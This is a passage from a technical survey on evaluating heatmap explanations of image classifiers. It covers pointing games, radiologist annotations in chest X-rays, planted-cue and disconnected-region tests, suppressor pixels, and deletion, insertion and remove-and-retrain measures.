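Occlusion blurs one patch at a time and records how far the detector's score falls. The region ensemble, which Kuturin and colleagues developed, combines three maps and follows the boundaries between areas of similar pixels. The edge map had the highest hit rate of all maps that could be scored on every photograph. The region ensemble matched the centred blob in average precision. The blob did even better against the explanation maps in an earlier run with a different detector, where it scored 68% in the pointing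 game and the best explanation map, occlusion, scored 53%. That detector had called 96 of the 100 edited photographs real, so there was little evidence of editing for the maps to highlight.

The blob does better when the edit is larger. For 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble had an average precision of 0.336 and the blob 0.290. For the eight with the largest edits, the ensemble had 0.743 and the blob 0.925, because an edit that fills much of the picture almost has to cover its centre. A dataset with larger objects can therefore raise every method's score while raising the blob's even more. Like Choe and colleagues, Kuturin and colleagues compare each map with the strongest simple control instead of random noise. They cite Choe and colleagues' paper for the finding that a preference for the centre explained most of the success of weakly supervised localisation.

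A map could also overlap well with the annotations without marking the regions that influenced the detector. When Kuturin and colleagues blurred the regions each map ranked highest, the blob and the edge map did no better than random noise at changing the score, while occlusion clearly did better. Another method passed this test even though its average precision was 0.138, below that of noise.

Several details of the scoring changed the results as much as the choice of method did. The detector receives only a central square of each photograph, but the first version of the scoring code stretched the maps over the whole photograph. Correcting this on the full set of 368 edited photographs raised the region ensemble's hit rate from 36% to 53%. The masks that marked the edited regions were also imprecise. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, so a map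 that pointed there could have been right. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the detector's output, had a hit rate of 80% in the main run, but only five of its 200 maps contained any positive values to score.

The detector recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake. Scoring every map as zero on the 125 that the detector missed lowers the region ensemble's average precision from 0.466 to 0.200 and the blob's from 0.462 to 0.175. The lower figures reflect the combined performance of the detector and the map, which is what a moderator would experience, but they are a poor basis for judging the map alone.

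### Radiologists' outlines

Chest X-rays also have a strong position effect, because the lungs are in roughly the same place in every image. To control for this, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged all the annotations in their training and validation sets and used the result as the map for every patient. They compared this map with eight heatmap methods on networks trained to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pneumonia. For a stronger comparison, they also trained a network on the annotations themselves. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. The heatmap results are for Inception v3, which did better than DenseNet-121 on pneumothorax.

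| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on annotations | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions of similar pixels, beat the average annotation. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it for pneumothorax and did worse for pneumonia, so a doctor would have learned no more about the location of either condition from the Grad-CAM map than from the average annotation, which is the same for every patient.

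Despite this success, XRAI failed the randomisation test. Even after Arun and colleagues had randomised every layer of the network, its maps resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients resembled each other. Part of XRAI's score may come from the way its regions follow anatomy. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network on annotations when the user needs to know the location. That is sound advice where annotations exist, but heatmaps are attractive because outlining thousands of X-rays is expensive.

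Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a human comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods, scoring only X-rays in which the classifier had correctly detected the finding. They turned the heatmaps into outlines with Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. Thresholds tuned on annotated images gave similar results.

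Grad-CAM with an ensemble of 30 trained DenseNet-121 networks generally did best. In the 2022 version of the preprint, its IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. The gap tended to be larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times in one image. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

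Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the brightest point of the heatmap lay on a device in only 36% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the model or the heatmap method causes the gap. But if they took the maps from DenseNet-121's last grid, where Grad-CAM is exact apart from the final ReLU, averaging the gradients cannot explain it. More likely causes are the coarse grid, features that draw on distant pixels, and a classifier that relies on something other than the outlined area. The gap is larger for small findings, which is consistent with the coarse grid being a cause.

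Wienholt and colleagues used the same outlines to test MedicalPatchNet, a network with fewer such ambiguities. It cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, runs each separately through the same convolutional network and averages the resulting logits. A patch's logit is therefore its exact contribution and depends only on the pixels inside it. Over the ten findings, MedicalPatchNet classified about as well as an ordinary network of the same type, with an AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.908. The table shows hit rates in percent. The patch logits come from MedicalPatchNet and the other maps from the ordinary network.

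| Finding | Patch logits | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 26.9 | 37.6 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 97.2 |
| Consolidation | 48.2 | 51.6 | 40.1 | 43.3 | 51.0 |
| Lung lesion | 56.4 | 21.6 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 85.0 |
| Pneumothorax | 79.4 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 100 |
| Support devices | 66.8 | 27.2 | 22.5 | 13.0 | 93.3 |
| Mean of all ten | 48.5 | 37.6 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 81.4 |

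The radiologist's column shows how uncertain the reference annotations can be. For consolidation, the point one expert chose lay inside the other experts' outline only about half the time, so no heatmap could be expected to do much better.

The patch logits had the highest mean, but they beat Grad-CAM for only four of the ten findings, with large leads for lung lesions, pneumothorax and support devices. The test included few lesions and pneumothoraces, so those two figures are very uncertain. The paper reports that MedicalPatchNet did best on nine findings, but that count uses the better of its two versions for each finding. The second version multiplies every patch logit by the image's overall probability for the finding. This scaling cannot change which patch is brightest within a single map, yet the hit rate for support devices fell from 66.8% with the first version to 40.9% with the second.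 Another step must have caused the drop, perhaps the averaging of maps from shifted copies of the X-ray.

Which method had the higher IoU depended on which images were counted. When the researchers counted only correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM++ averaged 23.8% and the patch logits 16.4%. When they added false alarms and missed findings, the patch logits scored slightly higher, at 5.6% against 5.4%. A false alarm or a miss always has an IoU of zero, so the second measure depends largely on how often a map is empty when the finding is absent. The comparison also involves two different networks, so a higher score for MedicalPatchNet could mean that it uses different evidence. Because MedicalPatchNet's map is exact down to the patch, the map's misses are informative about the model, as Draelos and Carin describe.

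Some medical studies report much closer agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps reached an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 91% against radiologists' lesion masks on 912 CT images. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how large the lesions were and how well a simple control, such as the average lesion mask, would score. Three radiologists also read the scans, always first without the heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but part of the gain may be due to having already seen the scans.

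Having clinicians rate heatmaps takes less work than having them outline objects. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found that 95% matched the expected region at least partly. They rated the maps' plausibility at an average of 4.39 out of 5, although 9% of the maps visibly highlighted artefacts. All 100 maps came from correctly classified X-rays, so the review left out the errors that can expose a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues show such an error in an X-ray wrongly classified as showing a pneumothorax. The patch logits and all three CAM methods highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax.

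## Testing on models whose evidence is known

Researchers can check heatmaps against the network's evidence more directly than object outlines allow by designing tests where they know the evidence in advance. They can cut the network off from part of the picture, which proves that the region had no influence. They can plant a cue that the label depends on, which can prove that a region was necessary. They can also build pictures from removable parts and take one out to measure how much the score depends on it.

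### Cutting off part of the picture

The grid pointing game (GridPG) puts four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence when shown individually. The score for a class is the share of the map's total positive values that falls in that class's quarter, so a uniform map scores 25%. Because the whole quarter counts, a map that highlights the water around a boat can score as well as one that highlights the boat.

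GridPG does not guarantee that the other three photographs are irrelevant. The network pools over the whole grid, so all four photographs can affect every logit. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first, probably because the breeds share features. If the first dog's quarter adds 6 to the logit for its breed and the second dog's quarter adds 2, a map that shows these contributions exactly scores only 75%.

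Rao and colleagues therefore devised two stricter settings, DiPart and DiFull, which give each photograph its own classification head.

| Setting | How the network processes the grid | What can affect a photograph's class score | Heat in another quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridPG | All four together, with pooling over the whole grid | All four photographs | May be correct |
| DiPart | All four together, with pooling over one quarter | The photograph, and any pixels its cells can draw on | Wrong on the last grid, possibly correct at pixel level |
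| DiFull | Each photograph separately | Only that photograph | Always wrong |

Blacking out the other photographs would give a weaker guarantee than DiFull, because a network can respond to the shape and position of a black square.

In DiPart and DiFull, the top left and bottom right photographs show the same class, which reveals the effect of Grad-CAM's averaging. Suppose each quarter has $n$ cells and a channel has weight $w$ in a linear head. The gradient of the top left score with respect to that channel is $w/n$ in the top left cells and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all $4n$ cells and applies the result, $w/4n$, everywhere. If the two photographs produce similar features, they get similar heat, and the localization score is about 50% at best.

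The results for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method and setting, fit this calculation. On the last grid, Grad-CAM did well in GridPG but worse in DiFull, where it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did the same, while LayerCAM, which has separate weights for each cell, did not. Gradient times input, which has the same formula as HiResCAM on the last grid, was nearly perfect in DiFull and about as good as Grad-CAM in GridPG. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same kind of Grad-CAM error with their blind strip, which was in place during training.

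A good DiFull score is evidence only about the region the test disconnects. Random noise confined to the correct quarter would score 100%. Pixel-level gradient maps scored nearly perfectly in DiFull because the gradients of disconnected pixels are zero. In GridPG, however, they put positive values outside the correct quarter almost as often as inside it.

The choice of layer accounted for much of the difference between methods. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last grid, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues compared methods on the same layer, several of the differences almost disappeared. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven networks, where Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM located the class poorly except near the final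 layer.

Blurring can also make a pixel-level map competitive. On VGG-11, integrated gradients blurred over a 257-pixel window scored higher in GridPG than Grad-CAM on the last grid. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to score poorly on the same grids. One explanation is that the network actually used the other photographs in those grids.

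### Planting a cue

Adding a cue to the training pictures does not ensure that the network uses it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background revealed the class, and treated the background as the correct evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) trained a network on the same data. The network was accurate when shown only the backgrounds, but also when shown only the animals, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

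To force the network to use the cue, they spoil the labels. They keep each label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add the cue according to the new labels. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r).$$

At $r=0.5$ the labels are coin flips, so the original content of a picture does not help predict its label. The probability of getting at least 190 of 200 test pictures right by guessing is about $10^{-44}$, so a network that does this must be using the cue.

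Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way to separate similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern. In each case one class had a cue, either a watermark, a stripe of noise, a stripe of shifted colours, a dimmed centre or a blurred border. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these, nearly all of a map's total absolute value should lie in the region the cue can occupy.

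None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. When the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP's average share was 69%, compared with 40% for a uniform map. During training, the networks came to rely more on the cue as their accuracy rose, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks showed a clear matching increase.

Grad-CAM was one of the methods that fell short, even though it is the same as CAM on ResNet-34 and therefore exact on the last grid. Cells outside the region may have picked up the cue from distant pixels. A cell can also contribute to the logit without helping to classify the picture. If a patch of sky adds 1 to the logit in every picture and the bias subtracts 1, the sky gets heat but contains no information about the class.

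When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird is useful too, so Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the credit for accuracy between the bird and the cue. For a perfect classifier, the cue's share should be at least $1.5-r$, which is 70% at $r=0.8$. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but the shares it gave to the other cues showed no such trend.

The absence of a cue can also be evidence. Suppose pictures of one class have a watermark at the top and pictures of the other class have one at the bottom. A network can classify the pictures using only the top edge, choosing the second class whenever that edge has no watermark. A faithful map would highlight the top edge in those pictures too. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by counting every place where any of the cues could appear. In their experiments, the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better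 than its absence.

### Heat where the marker is missing

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, describes a small experiment that raises this problem. One convolutional network learned to tell cats from cars using 300 pictures per class from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Another learned from the same pictures after Birchfield added a white 5-by-5-pixel square to the top left corner of every car picture. He counted how often each map's brightest point fell in that 5-by-5 area, which covers 2.4% of the picture.

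| Network | Test pictures | Accuracy | Pixel-gradient peak in corner | Grad-CAM peak in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without marker | With marker | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with marker | With marker | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with marker | Without marker | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

Birchfield treats the 92% as a success because Grad-CAM revealed the shortcut even in pictures without the marker. The accuracies support this reading. The second network clearly relies on the corner, and it may answer "cat" because the corner is empty.

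But the map is hottest over an ordinary piece of background. A user who didn't know about the marker might conclude that something visible there had raised the score. Whether the heat is misleading depends partly on the class. The missing marker can reasonably count as evidence for "cat", but it should count against "automobile", so a red corner would be hard to justify on a map for that class.

The type of pooling also matters. With average pooling and a linear head, the heatmap would be exact on the last grid. Other networks in the book that follow the same pattern use global max pooling, which keeps only each channel's highest value, so Grad-CAM can be brightest in a cell that had no effect on the logit. For example, suppose two channels, each with a weight of 1, have values of 3, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 3 across three cells. The logit is 3 + 3 = 6 and comes from the two outer cells, but the Grad-CAM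 map is proportional to 3, 4, 3, which makes the middle cell brightest.

Researchers also disagree about what a correct map would show. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, define an ideal heatmap for a network that relies on a stripe. If the stripe is missing from a picture of the class that normally has it, the ideal map highlights the stripe's usual place. In pictures of other classes without the stripe, it highlights the object. By this standard, heat in the empty corner is right for cars and wrong for cats, whereas Zhou and colleagues would accept it for both. If half of Birchfield's unmarked pictures were cats, at least 84% of the cat heatmaps peaked in the corner, so most of them would be acceptable to Zhou and colleagues but wrong by the EDS standard.

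Editing the pictures could settle whether the network responds to the marker's absence or to the background in that corner. It responds to the marker's absence if swapping the corners of two unmarked pictures leaves the score unchanged but adding the marker changes it.

### Looking for an unknown cue

Unlike Birchfield, an engineer checking a new classifier usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images of one class. They called a network "spurious" if adding the cue to pictures it had assigned to other classes made it reclassify more than 85% of them as the cued class, and "normal" if it reclassified fewer than 10%.

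They tested four gradient methods, none of them from the CAM family, and compared the maps using SSIM, the similarity score described earlier. The table shows the results for hand X-rays with a hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network and a map of the tag alone, tagged X-rays | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
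| Normal network and a map of the tag alone, tagged X-rays | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network did not use it. Heat on a suspicious tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

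The last row represents a user who has only untagged X-rays. High similarity would mean that the spurious network's maps look like a normal network's, so the user would have no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here, but their own guide treats values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, which means three of the four methods did produce different maps. The difference may still be useless as a warning, because maps from two normal networks with different starting weights might differ just as much.

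Cardozo and colleagues object to the similarity scores themselves. In a test with artificial heatmaps, noise containing no information about the network scored 0.996 on the comparison in the last row, and ideal maps scored 0.991. Instead of using these scores, they trained a classifier to recognise spurious networks from their heatmaps. They trained it on 70 spurious and 70 normal networks and tested it on 30 new ones of each kind. All the networks had been trained on simple drawn shapes. When the cue was a stripe, the classifier was right for 83% of the heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures of the cued class without the stripe, it was right 90% of the time.

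The heatmaps therefore contained information about the shortcut even when the cue was missing. But the classifier had learned from many networks with the same shortcut, and an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have such a set of networks. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see this information in the maps.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been told about possible spurious cues, the median rating for a network that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The median with SmoothGrad was also 3 among people who had been told about the cues. Only TCAV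 led these informed users to reject the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept for which the user supplies examples, so the user has to suspect the cue first. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also reports a user study, in which people relied on the predicted labels rather than the maps.

Heatmaps can highlight visible structures regardless of their role in training. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each class had it, and in a third, no pictures did. They then tested every network on the same pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods outside the CAM family.

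The watermark's presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to its area, while whether it had been related to the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps assigned substantial importance to the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and they resembled the output of a simple edge filter.

Some of that heat may be faithful, because the watermarks did affect the scores of the network trained without them. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on the balanced ones. But the heat did not show whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue. Grad-CAM did better in Birchfield's experiment, where its peak never fell on the marker for the network trained without it. However, that is a single small experiment, and a map can highlight a marker without peaking there.

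### Pictures built from parts

Computer-generated pictures let researchers choose exactly what is in a scene. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses scenes of simple objects and questions about them. If the question is about the colour of the small sphere, the heat should fall on that sphere, and a question about the cube should move the heat to the cube. A method that always highlights the most conspicuous object will therefore fail. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, and some results contradicted earlier comparisons.

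The question determines which objects someone needs to answer correctly, but the network may rely on other evidence. For example, if the only two spheres in a scene always had different colours, the network could work out the colour of one from the other.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) more directly measures what the network uses. Its cartoon birds consist of parts such as beaks, wings and feet, and the class depends on the combination. The software can redraw a bird without its beak, showing the background there instead of a black patch. The resulting drop in the class score measures the beak's importance, which can be compared with the heat on the beak. The researchers tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. A coarse class activation map is at a disadvantage in this test because a beak and an eye may share a cell. Removing one part at a time also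 misses redundant evidence, as in the saturated examples earlier.

Danese and colleagues use a simpler design for very large pictures. Their networks detect a checkerboard among squares with other patterns, so the location of the evidence is known. The brightest point of their own method's map fell on the checkerboard at least 99.5% of the time, even in pictures 8,192 pixels wide. But this result offers little evidence about how the method performs when the evidence is spread out. When the checkerboard is absent, there is also no such local evidence, since the network would have to examine the whole picture to rule it out.

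### Pixels that cancel noise

Knowing which pixels are related to the class does not settle which ones a good network should use. Suppose a picture has two pixels. The class $s$ is 1 or −1, and $n$ is random noise that has nothing to do with the class:

$$x_1 = s+n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad y = x_1-x_2 = s.$$

The second pixel contains no information about the class on its own, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise and makes the classification perfect. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the first pixel alone gives the right answer only 69% of the time. The second pixel is a suppressor variable, like the snow channel in the earlier dog example.

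| Class | Noise | Contribution of pixel 1 | Contribution of pixel 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

The sign of the −3 depends only on the noise, so the same −3 can appear whether the class is 1 or −1, even though it looks like evidence against class 1 in the first row. Clipping the −3 in the second row would leave only the contribution of 2, which looks like support for class 1 in a picture of class −1.

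Clark and colleagues describe how this could happen with a watermark that covers both a dog and some background. The part over the background is unrelated to the class, but a network could use it to subtract the watermark from the dog.

Researchers disagree about whether a map should highlight such pixels. Clark and colleagues, following earlier work, hold that a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the label. By that standard, any heat on pixel 2 is a mistake. But the network does use pixel 2, and a map that left it out would not be faithful. Changing it from 3 to −2 in the first row raises the score from 1 to 6. Someone checking what a network depends on needs to see pixel 2, but highlighting it could mislead someone trying to learn which parts of a scan are related to a disease.

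*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) applies the statistical standard to neural networks. Its pictures contain small Tetris shapes, each made of four squares, on noisy backgrounds. The shapes determine the class, in some versions through nonlinear rules. Where the researchers smoothed the noise, the pixels around a shape gave information about the noise underneath it and could act as suppressors. Popular explanation methods often did no better than random maps or edge filters, and they assigned importance to pixels unrelated to the class. The maps are therefore unreliable for finding informative pixels, but the results don't show how much of that importance misdescribes the networks, because a network that removes noise does use those pixels.

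Comparing many labelled pictures is a better way to tell whether a negative region is a suppressor or real evidence against the class than removing the region from one picture, because removal can change the score in both cases. If the noise averages zero, pixel 2's contribution averages zero in both classes, while pixel 1's averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other. In photographs, the comparison makes more sense for channels than for fixed positions, because objects appear in different places. It can still miss features that matter only in combination.

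### From test models to ordinary ones

All these tests use networks or pictures that researchers have altered, so a result applies to an ordinary model only if the cause of that result is also present there. Grad-CAM's error in DiFull occurs only when gradients differ between cells. In ResNet-18, DiFull's separate heads make the gradients differ, but the network's usual pooling does not. On the last grid, the error therefore matters only for networks like the original VGG-16. Zhou and colleagues' result for ResNet-34 is more likely to apply to ordinary ResNets, because they also have cells that draw on distant pixels.

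Good results are harder to transfer to ordinary classifiers. A network trained on coin-flip labels has only one useful cue to learn, while an ordinary classifier may combine many weak cues that can partly replace one another. Small changes in architecture can also affect the results. Blurring gradient-times-input maps helped on VGG-11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales feature values.

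Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a heatmap method before relying on it. The developer trains the intended type of network on data with a planted cue and checks whether the maps reveal it. The architecture and most of the picture content stay realistic, but the developer has to guess what kind of cue to plant. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the whole X-ray, so a heatmap may have no single region to highlight.

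## Testing by removing parts of the image

A removal test works on any classifier, whereas tests with planted cues or disconnected regions need a specially prepared model or dataset. The tester covers the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. In an early version, Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours and compared each heatmap's ordering of the squares with a random order. On one of their three datasets, gradient maps did worse than the random order.

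### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two tests that most later papers use. For deletion, the tester ranks all pixels by their value on the map and records the class's probability for the intact image. The tester then sets the highest-ranked pixels to a constant such as black, records the probability again, and repeats this until the whole image is blank. If $p_i$ is the probability after $i$ of $n$ steps, the score is the area under the curve:

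$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{i-1}+p_i}{2}.$$

In the deletion test, a low area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a high area is good.

Here is an invented example of deletion in four steps.

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
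|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 |

The area of 0.24 means little without the second row, because a fragile classifier gives a low area for any order of removal.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for the insertion test because an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas has sharp edges and might look like a balloon. They used black for the deletion test because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

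Comparisons with the random control can give very different results on different data. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* tested Grad-CAM on 200 photographs of hand signs. Grad-CAM clearly beat random order on both deletion (an area of 0.081 against 0.211) and insertion (0.888 against 0.605). In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) ran the same tests on 200 photographs of healthy and diseased vegetable crops. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ narrowly beat random order on insertion (0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902) but clearly lost to it on deletion (0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225).

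Mandal and colleagues explain that the evidence is spread over the whole leaf, so much of it remains after a compact region is removed. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for these photographs. But random deletion also scatters altered pixels across the picture, much like noise, and strong noise cut this network's accuracy from 99.6% to 20%. Random deletion may have outperformed heatmap-guided deletion because it damaged the images differently. Removing compact regions at random positions would be a fairer comparison.

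The two tests can also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because deletion's first steps stay close to a real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from one.

### A map that hides one pixel

Two other common measures, average drop and increase in confidence, need only one altered image per photograph. The tester rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, which darkens the regions with low values. Let $y_i$ be the class's probability for photograph $i$ and $o_i$ its probability for the darkened version. Over $N$ photographs, in percent,

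$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[o_i>y_i].$$

If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. If it rises from 0.8 to either 0.81 or 0.99, the drop is zero and the rise counts as one increase.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* that a useless map can easily score well. Their "Fake-CAM" is 1 everywhere except for the top left pixel, which is 0. The photograph hardly changes, so the average drop is almost zero. The change also raises the probability in nearly half of the photographs, and each rise counts in full, however small.

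Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, use the same example and call the problem a "fundamental flaw" in the two measures. They add a third measure, average gain, which is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the darkened image gains:

$$\mathrm{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,o_i-y_i)}{1-y_i}.$$

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent.

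| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 56.7 | 26.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 |

Average gain exposes Fake-CAM, but the comparison still favours Opti-CAM. For every photograph, Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that maximise the class's logit after darkening, which is almost exactly what all three measures score. With the same network, it did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.197 against 0.147) and insertion (0.620 against 0.663). Zhang and colleagues respond that those tests favour small, compact maps. The blind-strip experiment is stronger evidence against Opti-CAM, which put more of its map than Grad-CAM did on pixels that could not affect any score.

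Average drop also depends on details of the set-up. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and ImageNet's validation photographs, Poppi and colleagues report 33.0% and Zhang and colleagues 12.2%, although both report 8.6% for Score-CAM. A map that hides less of the image tends to reduce the classifier's confidence less, so the sigmoid head's lower average drops, described earlier, are weak evidence that its maps are faithful.

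Poppi and colleagues propose a measure that combines average drop with the map's size and its stability when the method is applied again to the darkened image. Fake-CAM scores near zero on this measure, but the measure also penalises a correct map of a network that uses most of the picture.

### Damage from the blank itself

Zhang and colleagues also used the annotated boxes to mask images given to VGG-16. The class lost 67% of its probability on average when they kept only the inside of the box, and 44% when they kept only the outside. Taken literally, these results mean that the surroundings mattered more than the object. Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks use context as well as objects. This is likely, but the masking also left large black areas that few training photographs have, which may account for part of both drops.

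The main problem with removal tests is that the classifier was not trained on partly blank pictures, so its score may fall because the picture looks strange, even if the missing region was unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Then they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, and its accuracy was 63.5%. The remaining pixels contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

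### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester makes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. The tester repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Because each new network is trained on images with these blanks, its accuracy can fall only for lack of information. A good map should therefore make accuracy fall quickly.

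One experiment used artificial data with 16 features, four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking put those four last. Without retraining, removing features in this order still lowered accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the 12 uninformative features had been removed.

On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random order, and usually did worse. Two methods that combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. The study did not include Grad-CAM, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where it was among the best methods. According to the paper, smoothness may have helped, since blurring the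 maps from the paper's own method brought them up to Grad-CAM's level.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for every combination of method and removal level to average out chance differences.

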